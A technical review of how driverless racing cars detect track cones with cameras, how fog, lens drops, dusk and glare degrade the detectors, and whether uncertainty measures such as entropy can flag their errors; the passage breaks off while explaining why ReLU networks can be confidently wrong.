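# Camera Perception in Driverless Racing Under Changing Weather, and Uncertainty as a Safeguard

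## How a driverless racing car sees the track

Driverless racing is motor sport in which software drives the car. Sensors record the track, an onboard computer works out where the edges are and which path to take, and motors work the steering, throttle and brakes. Most cars carry cameras, and the software that finds the track in their images is usually a neural network, a program that learns to recognise things from thousands of labelled pictures. Teams often take most of those pictures on dry days in decent light. Rain, fog, low sun and dusk produce images unlike the ones the network learned from, and its answers can become wrong while its confidence scores stay high.

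### The races

Formula Student is an international competition in which university students design, build and race single-seater cars. Its German event added a driverless contest in 2017, which a team from ETH Zurich won. The team's paper, *AMZ Driverless* (Kabzan, Valls and colleagues, 2019), describes the main race as ten laps of a closed circuit up to 500 m long and at least 3 m wide. The car has no map of the circuit beforehand. Plastic cones about 33 cm tall mark the edges, and neighbouring cones on the same side can be up to 5 m apart. Blue cones mark the left edge, yellow the right, large orange ones the start and finish, and small orange ones the entry and exit lanes, according to *FSOCO* (2020), which presents a shared set of labelled cone images.

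The British competition, Formula Student UK AI, lends every team the same electric car, which reaches about 30 km/h, and the teams add their own sensors and computer. Teams in the German competition build the whole car and pass 100 km/h in the 75 m acceleration run. Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026) compare the contests in *(hu)Man vs. Machine* and explain that a team in the British event loses time for hitting a cone and has its run voided for leaving the track.

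The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) races modified Super Formula single-seaters on a Formula 1 circuit at more than 200 km/h. There are no cones, and each team has a full map before the start, so the sensors mainly have to find the other cars. In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) list seven cameras on the car alongside radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), but their winning software detected rivals from lidar and radar. The Indy Autonomous Challenge is another full-size contest, in which university teams program identical single-seaters. Such leagues provide better evidence about speed and crashes than about how camera networks perform in the rain.

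F1TENTH and DeepRacer use model cars small enough to pick up. Crashes cost little, so researchers can deliberately cause failures that would be too risky with a full-size vehicle.

### From one camera frame to a steering command

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes the software on the Oxford Brookes University car, an entrant in the British event. A stereo camera takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions, while a lidar scans the ground ahead. The image goes to YOLOv11 Nano, a small object detector, which is a network that finds objects in a picture, draws a box round each and labels it. This car's detector uses four labels, which are blue, yellow, small orange and large orange cone.

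A box in an image is not yet a place on the track. Fontan-Costas, Diaz-Cacho and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments*, who ran a similar camera and detector on the organisers' car, show the missing step. The two pictures give the cone's distance z. If the cone sits at pixel column u, the image centre at column c, and the lens has focal length f in pixels, the cone's sideways position is

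x = z (u − c) / f

An error in the distance or in the placing of the box therefore shifts the cone's estimated position on the track. Their median error stayed under half a metre out to 7 m, but half a metre is a sixth of the width of a 3 m track. They also point out that lenient scoring counts a box that overlaps the cone only loosely as a hit, even though it puts the cone in the wrong place and the mistake passes into the map and the path. They therefore gave a stricter score 80% of the weight in tuning.

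On the Oxford Brookes car, the software next merges the cones from camera and lidar into a map measured in metres and locates the car on it. A planner draws a path between the two rows and turns it into a speed request and a steering angle.

A second network, a classifier, runs beside this chain. A classifier assigns a whole image, or a crop of one object, to one class from a fixed list. This one labels the road ahead in the camera image as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right, seven classes in all. "Straight" means a deviation of less than 15 degrees from the direction the car is pointing, and "hard" means more than 60. If the classifier's output is too uncertain, the controller lowers the speed request just before the command goes to the vehicle.

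Amaritei and colleagues measured a delay of 277 ms from sensor to actuator with the 2025 version of the software. In that time the car travels about 2.3 m at 30 km/h, and would travel about 15 m at 200 km/h.

### How a missed or mislabelled cone bends the path

A single cone can strongly affect the route chosen by the planner on the ETH Zurich car. The planner joins neighbouring cones into a net of triangles, marks the midpoint of each edge, and builds a tree of possible routes through those midpoints. It penalises routes for sharp changes of angle, varying track width, uneven gaps between cones, cone colours on the wrong side, and a length far from the sensors' range of about 10 m. The software follows the route with the lowest total penalty and repeats the calculation every 50 ms.

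If the detector misses one blue cone on a bend where the cones stand 5 m apart, the gap on that side grows to about 10 m. The triangles across the gap stretch and their midpoints move, so the planner may rank a route that cuts the corner above the true one. Kabzan and colleagues found more errors in the predicted track when consecutive cones stood over 5 m apart. They varied the track layout, not the detector, but a missed cone creates the same kind of gap.

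If the software mistakes a blue cone for a yellow one, it places a right-hand marker on the left edge of the track, and the colour term makes the correct route score worse. An "unknown" label does far less harm, because the colour term drops to zero and the software chooses the route by geometry. The Zurich team therefore trained the network that reads cone colours from lidar with a much heavier penalty for confusing blue with yellow than for outputting "unknown".

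At the German race, 4.2% of the planned paths ran outside the real track, but none ended the team's run. They all left the track more than 7 m ahead of the car, which was driving at 3 m/s on its first, map-building lap, so it had time to plan more than forty new paths before reaching that point. At 70 km/h, a car covers 7 m in 0.36 seconds. In *The Software Stack That Won the Formula Student Driverless Competition*, Alvarez, Denner and colleagues (2022) report that the logs of an earlier Karlsruhe car showed it was "regularly on the verge of taking a wrong turn" and corrected itself only in the last second. *Accurate Mapping and Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2020) states that, on an unknown track, the distance at which the car can reliably identify the boundaries limits its speed.

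Driverless racing cars usually guard against such errors by observing each cone repeatedly. In *Lightweight LiDAR-Based Cone Detection Framework Using Random Forest for Formula Student Driverless*, Mező-Kerekes, Praksz and Liu (2026) present a lidar system that misses about one cone in forty, and they argue that consecutive scans are unlikely to repeat the same mistake. If misses were independent, the same cone would be missed in three scans in a row about once in 65,000 tries. The Zurich software also uses repeated observations. It counts how often it has detected each cone and how often it has failed to when the cone should have been in view, and it rejects a batch of observations that matches too few well-established cones.

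The arithmetic assumes that detection errors are independent, but in bad weather they are not. A droplet on the lens covers the same patch of the image frame after frame, and fog makes all the distant cones fainter at once. Lidar is not a proven solution either, since Mező-Kerekes and colleagues have not tested theirs in rain or fog.

### Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For class k with score zₖ,

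pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's confidence is the probability of the class it chooses. If the seven-class network gives "left-hard" 0.90, its confidence is 0.90. The formula has no option for "none of these", so even a photograph of an empty car park gets seven probabilities that add up to 1.

Whether a confidence of 0.90 deserves trust depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If the network identifies the bend correctly in about 90 of every 100 frames to which it gives a confidence near 0.90, it is calibrated at that level. If it is right in only 60, it is overconfident, and a car that keeps its speed because of that confidence will arrive too fast at the four bends in ten that the network mislabelled. Manchingal and colleagues regard overconfidence as a core fault of current perception networks. Calibration also depends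 on the images, so a network can be well calibrated on dry frames and badly calibrated on wet ones.

A camera detector can fail in new conditions because of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use. In *Worsening Perception*, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) trained a cone detector for racing on daylight images and tested it as the light faded on a winter's day. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects, was 63.9 in the late afternoon and 1.0 on night images taken 20 minutes later. Teams can narrow the gap by collecting more varied images, but they cannot cover every condition. The Karlsruhe team, for example, trained its cone classifier on test runs in different light and weather.

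### Two kinds of uncertainty, and one number

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. When a drop of water hides the coloured part of a cone, the network can only guess whether the cone is blue or yellow, however many wet cones it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model learned. A network that was never trained on cones at dusk may fail on one that a person can easily make out, and adding pictures taken at dusk to the training set would help.

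The tests in failing light probably involve both kinds of uncertainty. Preliminary work by Fursa and colleagues suggested that training on dark images improved results, which points to a gap in the data. But their night images remained unusable, which suggests that the camera had recorded too little information. The distinction matters in practice because a team can fix an epistemic gap over the winter, whereas a wet lens needs wiping or a different sensor.

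Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over the classes. With probabilities p₁ to p₇ it is

H = − Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

in bits, and a class with probability zero adds nothing. Three predictions from the seven-class network fix the scale:

- All weight on "straight": H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- Half on "left-medium" and half on "left-hard": H = −(½ × −1) − (½ × −1) = 1 bit.
- One seventh on each class: H = −7 × (1/7) × log₂(1/7) = log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits, the highest value possible.

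A prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly among the other six has an entropy of about 0.73 bits. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats instead, with a maximum of 1.95. Manchingal and colleagues report entropies as high as 2.45 for seven classes, so their figures must be in bits, although one passage of their paper labels them nats.

Entropy has some limits as a warning signal. It measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, not whether the prediction is correct, so a network that assigns all its probability to the wrong bend has an entropy of 0. Entropy also does not depend on which classes share the probability. An even split between "left-medium" and "left-hard" gives 1 bit, and so does one between "left-hard" and "right-hard", where a mistake would send the car off the track. A single entropy value does not separate aleatoric from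 epistemic uncertainty. If a detector misses a cone, it draws no box, so there is no prediction to compute entropy from, whereas a whole-image classifier gives a prediction for every frame.

### Why racing is a hard case

Kabzan and colleagues estimate that a car needs to know the track two seconds ahead to use its full potential. At 80 km/h that is more than 40 m, beyond the range of their sensors, so the car builds a map on a slow first lap and then uses the map to race. A perception error on the first lap can end up in the map.

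Student cars also have little computing power to spare. Mező-Kerekes and colleagues note that many teams cannot afford top hardware without giving up something else on the car. Fontan-Costas and colleagues chose a smaller detector because a larger one was noticeably slower and not significantly more accurate. Karlsruhe left its cameras out of the 2021 competitions because the team judged that extending the median detection range by 5 m, to 40 m, did not justify the extra delay, complexity and computing load. Any method of estimating uncertainty has to run within the same limits. The full-size A2RL car has much more computing power, with a 16-core processor and a workstation graphics card.

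Conditions can also change from one lap to the next. Fursa and colleagues mention fading light and drops that stick to the lens on a wet track, whether or not it is still raining.

A road vehicle can slow down or hand control to a person when its perception is uncertain. Fursa and colleagues call this "fundamentally opposed" to the aims of autonomous racing, and Hoffmann and colleagues describe racing as a field that penalises overly cautious driving. Racing does penalise needless caution, but in the British event a car that leaves the track loses its run, so slowing for a bend the network has misread can be the faster choice. To be useful, a safeguard has to slow the car on the frames the network misreads and avoid slowing it on the rest.

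### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest way to check a safeguard is to test it on stored images. These tests measure how many cones a detector misses in rain or glare, and whether uncertainty is higher on the frames it gets wrong. They cannot show whether the car would have stayed on the track, because no car is being driven. Engineers can use theory to calculate how much a car must slow, or how early an alarm must come, to stay within given limits, provided the theory's assumptions about sensors, delay and grip hold.

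In a closed-loop test, the model's output can steer or slow the vehicle and so change what the camera records next. In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same fog bank a thousand times without damaging a car. Simulators are weakest at reproducing the camera's input. *Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025) describes earlier racing simulators as using either crude sensor models or simplified inputs in place of real perception, and the Zurich team's simulator skipped the cameras and supplied noisy cone positions directly. Such a simulator can test how well a planner tolerates errors in cone positions, but not how rain causes those errors.

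Track tests include the real lens, delay and tyres, but they allow few runs and nobody can control the weather. Race and fleet records cover events with real consequences, but they seldom isolate the cause, because a car that spins on a wet track may have lost grip rather than failed to detect the cones. Model-scale cars and road vehicles supply evidence where racing has none. However, a model car's crash reveals little about how tyres behave at 200 km/h, and a road car can slow down without a competitive penalty.

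## Image tests of how much perception is lost in rain, fog and glare

Fog, rain and low sun change a camera image in different ways. Thin fog makes a cone faint, but a network can learn to detect it. A large drop on the lens can hide the cone completely, and then more training does not help. Most image tests combine such cases into a single detection score.

### How fog washes out a cone

Fog droplets hang in the air between the cone and the camera. They scatter some of the cone's light away, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. The standard model of a foggy image adds the two effects pixel by pixel:

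I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and I is the brightness the camera records. The object is d metres away, β measures how thick the fog is, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through.

A detector finds a cone by its difference from the track around it. Cone and track are at nearly the same distance, so fog adds the same light, A(1 − t), to both, and the difference between them shrinks to t times its clear-air value. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. If visibility is 50 m, then exp(−50β) = 0.05, so β = ln 20 / 50, or about 0.06 per metre. A cone at distance d metres then keeps exp(−0.06d) of its contrast, which is about 55% at 10 m, 30% at 20 m and 9% at 40 m.

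Colour fades at the same rate. Suppose a blue cone has red, green and blue values of 40, 70 and 160 in clear air, and the fog is a light grey with 200 in each channel. At 20 m the camera records a pale grey-blue of about 152, 161 and 188, and the gap between the blue and red channels drops from 120 to 36. A 33 cm cone is also only about 12 pixels tall at that distance, with a focal length of 700 pixels.

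A gap of 36 levels out of 255 is still well above a decent camera's noise in daylight, so failures in moderate fog are probably in large part a training problem. However, the formula gives an optimistic estimate because it assumes uniform fog and ignores light that scatters several times, which softens edges.

### Drops, spray, wet tarmac and low sun

Rain affects the image by leaving a film of water on the sensor and by weakening the signal on its way there, according to the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024). *The Rain Test Domain*, which describes an outdoor rain facility for testing car sensors, reports that falling drops scatter, absorb and reflect light. A student car has to detect cones within a few tens of metres, so water on the lens probably matters more than water in the air.

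A drop on the lens cover is much closer than the camera's focus distance, so it appears as a soft-edged blob. The drop also acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, squeezing a distorted, often upside-down view of the scene into a few hundred pixels. A cone behind it may blur, stretch or disappear. A thin film of water blurs the whole frame. On a stereo camera, a drop on only one of the two lenses makes the software compare a sharp view with a smeared one, so the distance it calculates may be wrong even if the detector boxes the cone correctly.

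Spray from tyres acts like a small bank of fog that travels with the car ahead, so it matters most in races with several cars. A student car that runs alone has only its own spray to deal with. Wet tarmac can reflect a cone, so that a second, upside-down cone appears beneath the real one. It also reflects the bright sky, which makes a dark track look pale and a yellow cone stand out less.

Glare damages an image in two ways. A pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image cannot go above 255, so where the sun or its reflection pushes every pixel to that limit, cone and track look identical and the information is lost. Further from the sun, light scattered inside the lens, or by dirt and drops on it, brightens the image and reduces contrast. If a cone has a brightness of 120 and the track 60, the cone is twice as bright, but adding 100 to both makes them 220 and 160, a ratio of about 1.4. The camera's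 automatic exposure may then darken the whole frame, bringing cones in the shade closer to black.

### Missed, mislabelled and false cones

A detector can miss a cone, give it the wrong colour, or draw a box where no cone stands, and each error changes the planned path differently. Fog and drops mainly cause misses, fading colour makes blue and yellow easier to confuse, and reflections can produce false cones.

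The mAP score does not distinguish between these. To calculate it, researchers label every cone by hand. They count a detector's box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the hand-drawn box closely enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require an IoU of at least 0.5. They then rank the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each step down the list, calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real cones found so far. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes.

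Under this scoring, a missed blue cone lowers recall for blue. Labelling a blue cone yellow also lowers recall for blue, and it adds a false box to the yellow class. A fall of 20 points could therefore come from many misses or a smaller number of colour errors, and a team would need separate counts to know which errors will reach its planner. The two racing studies of lens drops and failing light report only the combined score.

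### Five cone detectors at dusk and behind a wet lens

Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022), in *Vision in adverse weather*, compared five detectors on images from a racing car. All five are now old, and Oxford Brookes, the university behind the study, runs a much later detector on its car. The individual scores are therefore out of date, but few racing studies have used real images to measure how much perception is lost in bad weather.

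Teeti and colleagues collected images of 10,125 blue and yellow cones in sunny conditions and trained detectors on 70% of them. They tested the detectors on the remaining 30%, on 1,548 cones filmed in low light after sunset, and on 1,197 cones filmed through a lens with drops that hid or distorted some of them. The training images included no low light or drops. The researchers then retrained the detectors on the sunny images plus artificial night and droplet images, and repeated the tests.

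In the table, the number before each arrow is the mAP after training only on sunny images, and the number after it is the mAP after retraining with both kinds of artificial weather. The speeds are for a computer with a modest graphics card in the racing car.

| Detector | Sunny test | Dusk test | Droplet test | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 89 → 89 | 43 → 68 | 53 → 58 | 75 |
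| Scaled YOLOv4 | 93 → 86 | 21 → 66 | 54 → 55 | 9 |
| YOLOv5s | 95 → 97 | 22 → 74 | 53 → 61 | 14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97 → 97 | 23 → 71 | 57 → 60 | 3 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 45 → 37 | 24 → 25 | 43 → 37 | 27 |

When trained only on sunny images, the four detectors that worked well in sunshine fell from an average score of about 94 to 27 at dusk and 54 with drops. EfficientDet scored 45 in sunshine, so its loss of only two points with drops is little evidence that it resists rain. The sunny scores are probably inflated for all five detectors, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

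Faster R-CNN scored highest in sunshine, with 97, eight points ahead of YOLOv3-tiny. At dusk it scored 23, about half of YOLOv3-tiny's score. It is also much slower. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 2.8 m between frames processed by Faster R-CNN and 11 cm between frames processed by YOLOv3-tiny. A few extra points of accuracy may not make up for the longer gap between frames.

Teeti and colleagues call the low-light set "Real Night", but it was shot in early evening light. Their two test sets have exactly as many cones as the sets that Fursa and colleagues, an overlapping team from the same university, labelled "Sunset" and "Heavy droplets" a year earlier. The papers probably used the same test images and so are one body of evidence. On the sunset set, Fursa's YOLOv3-tiny scored 27.3 and Teeti's scored 43. The teams trained on different images and used different image sizes, so the gap gives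 an idea of how much such a score can vary in the same weather.

### Why artificial weather helped at dusk and hardly helped with drops

Teeti and colleagues made the artificial images with CycleGAN, which gives photographs of one kind the look of another without needing matched pairs. It trains two networks together, one that turns sunny pictures into night pictures and one that does the reverse. A picture that goes through both must come out nearly unchanged, which keeps the cones in place. The boxes drawn on the sunny originals therefore still fit the artificial images, so nobody had to label those by hand.

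The team took the night style from a YouTube video of a winter ride through London and the droplet style from its own pictures. This produced 911 artificial night images and 800 artificial droplet images, 70% of which went into training. The team tested only on real dusk and droplet images.

With both sorts of artificial weather, four of the five detectors gained an average of 42.7 points at dusk and 4.4 points with drops. These averages exclude EfficientDet, which gained almost nothing at dusk and lost six points with drops. Including it lowers the average gains to about 34 and 2 points, based on the rounded scores in the table.

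Teeti and colleagues give two reasons why retraining helped more at dusk than with drops. One is that the detectors started lower at dusk, so they had more room to improve. That explains only part of the difference, because retraining also closed a larger share of the gap at dusk. The four detectors scored about 66 points below their sunny scores at dusk and 39 points below with drops. Retraining closed nearly two thirds of the gap at dusk and about a tenth of the gap with drops.

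The other reason is that the artificial nights were better imitations. The team compared them with the real pictures that had supplied the style, using a measure called FID:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + trace(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½)

A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. μᵣ and Σᵣ are the average and spread of those numbers for real pictures, and μₛ and Σₛ are the same for synthetic ones. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. The night images scored 83.56 and the droplet images 138.39. The authors suggest that night scenes are easier to generate because they contain fewer colours and less detail.

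The runs with only one kind of artificial weather also suggest that the detectors learned very little about drops from the artificial drops, and that most of the 4.4 points probably came from seeing more varied pictures of any kind. Adding artificial nights alone raised the score on real droplet images by an average of 4.5 points across the five detectors. Adding artificial drops alone changed it by about −0.4 points on average, based on the rounded scores. (The paper's text gives "a slight degradation of 1.2 pp" for this case, which does not match its table. Without EfficientDet, the table shows a gain of about that size.)

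The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations for this. The artificial drops may have been too unlike real ones to be useful for training. Or real drops may hide so much of some cones that the image contains nothing to learn from, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. Training on real droplet images would help settle the question, but the team kept its 1,197 real cones for testing. The answer is clearer for dusk. The YOLOv5s score rose from 22 to 74 with the same camera and the same frames, so the images already contained the information and the problem was the training set.

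However, retraining lowered Scaled YOLOv4's score on sunny images by seven points. The authors link such losses to the design of the layers that combine fine and coarse image detail. But Faster R-CNN has the same design and lost no points, so testing five detectors is not enough to establish the link.

### Reproducing the loss instead of the look

Artificial weather also lets a team produce bad perception on demand and test how its mapping and planning software copes. Fursa and colleagues built a tool that degrades the camera feed while the car is running. They wanted the detector to lose as much accuracy as it loses in real weather, and did not try to make the pictures look like rain.

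The team first measured the real losses in perception. People drove the car round two cone circuits and recorded 27 sets of images in good light, in fading light, and with water sprayed on the lens by hand. The team labelled 23,990 cones in 3,058 images. It averaged five people's severity grades for each droplet set and ordered the low-light sets by time. The detector was YOLOv3-tiny.

| Severity | Drops on the lens (mAP) | Fading light (mAP) |
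|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| 1 | 79.6 (very light) | 63.9 (late afternoon) |
| 2 | 76.3 (light) | 27.3 (sunset) |
| 3 | 73.0 (moderate) | 4.3 (dusk) |
| 4 | 58.7 (heavy) | 1.0 (night) |

Raindrops barely affected detection until they often hid the cones. Loss of light reduced it far more. In the right-hand column, the 74 from Teeti and colleagues' retrained detectors belongs to the sunset row. They did not test the two darker conditions.

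The tool simulates drops by laying circles of varying transparency over the image at random positions, and dusk by lowering the brightness. Each effect has one setting between 0 and 1. The team ran the detector on clean images while increasing the setting, until the score matched one of the real measurements. The score fell roughly in a straight line as the drops became stronger, and roughly exponentially as the light faded. In the simulator, a dimming value of 0.78 lowered the score to 27.3, the same as at sunset.

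On a laptop processor, the drop effect took 8 ms per image and dimming took 3 ms, compared with the 277 ms delay between sensor and actuator on the more recent Oxford Brookes car. The drop effect can therefore run in the car's own software during a dry session, and a team can test the same "wet lens" repeatedly. Clean simulated images scored 71.5, about eight points below clean real ones, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the effects grew stronger. A setting tuned in the simulator thus gives a pessimistic estimate for the real car, although the estimate is of little use near darkness, where both scores approach zero.

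A detector can have the same mAP with artificial drops as in real rain and still make different mistakes. A real drop bends and smears what is behind it, and it stays in place for many frames. If the artificial circles moved from frame to frame, a cone hidden in one frame would reappear in the next, and a planner that relies on repeated sightings would cope better than it would in real rain. Fursa and colleagues accept that their drops do not look real and argue that only the detector's output matters to the software that uses it. That argument holds if the errors occur in the same places and last as long as they would in real rain, which a single mAP score does not measure.

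### Artificial rain on a road test track

Road researchers have better control over the rain. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, presents a set of 1,231 images called SensorRainFall. The team drove an instrumented car towards a parked red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track where towers every 10 m can produce rain. The images show the targets from about 4 m to 250 m away in clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights.

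*Perception Characteristics Distance* leaves it unclear how hard it rained. Its main text gives a rate of 64 mm/h for all the rainy runs, but its supplement gives two nominal rates, 20 and 40 mm/h, checked with a laser instrument that measures falling drops. The results have a single "rainy daylight" category, so readers can't match the scores to a particular rate.

Jiang and colleagues wanted a score in metres, because a driver or a controller needs to know how far ahead the detector can be trusted. For every image they multiply the detector's confidence by the IoU of its box. They call the product y. It is near 1 when the box fits and the confidence is high, and 0 when the box is in the wrong place. They plot y against distance, fit a smooth curve for its average, and divide the road into stretches within which the scatter around the curve is about constant. Treating the scatter as normally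 distributed, they calculate for every distance x how likely y is to exceed a chosen quality y*. The perception characteristics distance is then

PCD = max { x : P(y > y*) > p* }

where p* is the required probability. Suppose the curve stands at 0.6 and y* is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, y exceeds 0.5 with a probability of 84%. If it is 0.3, the probability falls to 63%. With p* at 70% the steady detector passes at that distance and the erratic one fails, although their averages are equal. To avoid depending on one choice of thresholds, the researchers also average PCD over many pairs of y* and p*.

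The table gives this average for the parked car, in metres.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

In daylight, rain cut detection distance by 7% for Grounding DINO and DyHead, but by 45% for Deformable DETR, the best of the five detectors on a clear day. A racing team that picks its detector on dry images could therefore choose one that does much worse in rain. Jiang and colleagues recorded no dry night, so the further loss at night may come from darkness, from rain, or from headlights and lamps shining on wet surfaces.

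Ordinary average precision would have been misleading here because the pedestrian was farther away in the rainy-day pictures (a median of 156 m) than in the clear-day ones (106 m). A lower score in rain might therefore reflect the pedestrian's smaller size in the image. PCD includes distance in the measurement. The pedestrian results are less consistent than those for the car. In rainy daylight, PCD fell for four of the five detectors but rose from 27 m to 35 m for GLIP. The pedestrian was a dummy that wore a plastic poncho in every run, wet or dry, and pilot tests had shown that the poncho made it easier to see.

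PCD also has weaknesses. Confidence is one of its two inputs, so a detector that stays confident under distribution shift scores higher whenever its box is roughly right. PCD is defined as the farthest distance that passes, so a detector that fails at 40 m and recovers at 60 m can still score 60 m. The detectors' task was also easier than cone detection, which requires finding a dozen small objects and getting their colours right. Each detector only had to return its most confident "car" or "person" in a scene with one known target, with no penalty for extra boxes of lower confidence.

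Artificial rain also differs from natural rain. A rate in millimetres per hour does not determine what a camera sees, because a few large drops can deliver as much water as many small ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore compares simulated rain with a library of drop sizes measured in natural rain, and looks for the closest natural match at each point along the test path. It also uses 728 recordings from RainSense, a set of sensor data from real rain, but these stop at 20 mm/h and cannot be used to check results at 40 or 64 mm/h. *RainSense* (Xia, 2025) reports blurred camera images and sparse, weak lidar returns in heavy rain, while radar hardly changed.

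### Fog and sun height in a simulator

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the CARLA driving simulator because no track can supply every mixture of fog, cloud and sun. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), they had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog density, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign, which made 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second round of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

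The researchers ran five detectors, trained on everyday photographs, on every frame and averaged the detectors' probabilities for the sign. They counted a run as safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed above 0.75 after that.

Fog density and sun height mattered most. Thicker fog lowered the probabilities at every degree of obstruction, and the detectors' outputs were most erratic with the thickest fog and the lowest sun. In the second round, an altered stop sign in clear weather under a high sun received an average probability of about 0.40 at 25.55 m. With fog at 71% and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, the same sign received 0.02. Because fog and sun height both changed, the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

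In other examples from the paper, an ambulance hid part of the sign. In clear weather, the average did not pass 0.75 until the car was 13.55 m away. In rain at night, it passed at about 12.55 m, and with cloud, rain, fog and darkness together, it passed at 11 to 12 m. The ambulance caused most of the delay, and the weather added one to two and a half metres.

The ranking of fog above rain also depends on how CARLA draws them. Fog density of 67% and precipitation of 67% are simulator settings, and neither corresponds to a measured visibility or rainfall rate. Vassilev and colleagues note that the simulator is not photorealistic, that it simplifies weather in particular, and that its camera produces no motion blur at speed. They also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person, but not in bad weather, so those runs do not test the ranking. The result agrees with the optics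 and with the racing data on failing light, but it does not prove that fog is a bigger problem for a racing team than a wet lens.

The lowest sun angle in the first round was −10 degrees, which is below the horizon, and the researchers treat it as night. "Low sun" in their headline result therefore means darkness in many of the scenarios, so the result provides little evidence about driving into a bright sunset.

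### The gap where glare should be

The study does include one case described as severe glare, with the sun straight ahead of the car and a stop sign altered in colour, contrast and texture. The average probability was about 0.40 at 25.55 m and fluctuated until the car was roughly 8 m from the sign. But the altered sign also received about 0.40 at 25.55 m under a high sun with no glare, and its probability also settled only at about 8 m, so the alteration seems to account for most of the poor result. The sun's height in the glare case was again −10 degrees, and a real sun 10 degrees below the horizon cannot shine into a lens.

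Neither racing study isolates glare. Fursa and colleagues briefly tried a sun-flare effect from an image-editing library and considered it one of the library's more realistic effects, but they report no score for it. Their "ideal" images were taken in bright but overcast conditions, without strong shadows or lens flare. This is a sensible baseline for measuring the effects of raindrops and dusk, but it means that neither the clean nor the degraded images include direct sunlight, a common racing condition.

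A team could easily test the effect of glare by driving the same lap in the morning and in the late afternoon, so that the sun is behind the car on a given straight in one session and ahead of it in the other. The team would then compare missed cones and colour errors on that straight, and count saturated pixels in each frame. A second camera pointing a few degrees away from the sun would show whether a cone was impossible to see or just hard for the detector to find.

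### From a lower score to a car off the track

mAP alone doesn't show whether a car can still drive the track, because it ignores how frames follow one another and gives every cone of a class equal weight. For example, a cone detector might fall from 79 mAP to 59 when raindrops cover the lens. The car may still finish the lap if the missed cones are distant ones that it detects half a second later, or if they lie on a straight where the planner can bridge the gap. With the same score, it may leave the track at the first bend if one drop hides the outer cones frame after frame.

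The score also leaves out everything that follows detection. The tests of drops and dusk did not measure errors in stereo distance, which Fursa and colleagues list as future work. People drove the car in their wet-lens tests, so detection errors could not affect its steering. The water came from a spray bottle, so the track was not necessarily wet, and a car on a wet track has less grip to correct a late decision.

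*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), covers closed-course tests of four popular crossover models with automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. In moderate to heavy simulated rain, the braking tests ended in a collision 17% of the time at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% of the time at 35 mph (56 km/h), according to Butcher (2021) in *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions*. A detector could have scored almost the same on stored frames from both sets of runs, because the extra speed mostly reduces the time to react.

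## Image tests of whether uncertainty reveals the errors

Image tests can also check whether a network is more uncertain when it is wrong. Researchers know the correct answer for each stored image, so they can compare the network's uncertainty on correct predictions with its uncertainty on mistakes.

### Why a network can be sure and wrong

Softmax divides all the probability among a network's known classes, but that alone does not make the network overconfident. A classifier for blue, yellow and orange cones could assign each colour a probability of one third when the image shows a smear of water. Overconfidence can arise because the probabilities depend on the differences between the class scores, and those differences can be large on an unfamiliar image.

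Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. This divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network's scores change linearly. An input that moves far enough in one direction enters a region that has no outer edge in that direction, so the scores keep changing at a constant rate. For example, if blue and yellow start with equal scores and blue gains 0.5 on yellow with every unit of distance, then blue leads by 1 after two units and, ignoring orange, gets a probability of 73%. After ten units it leads by 5 and gets 99.3%, although the image has not become any more like a blue cone.

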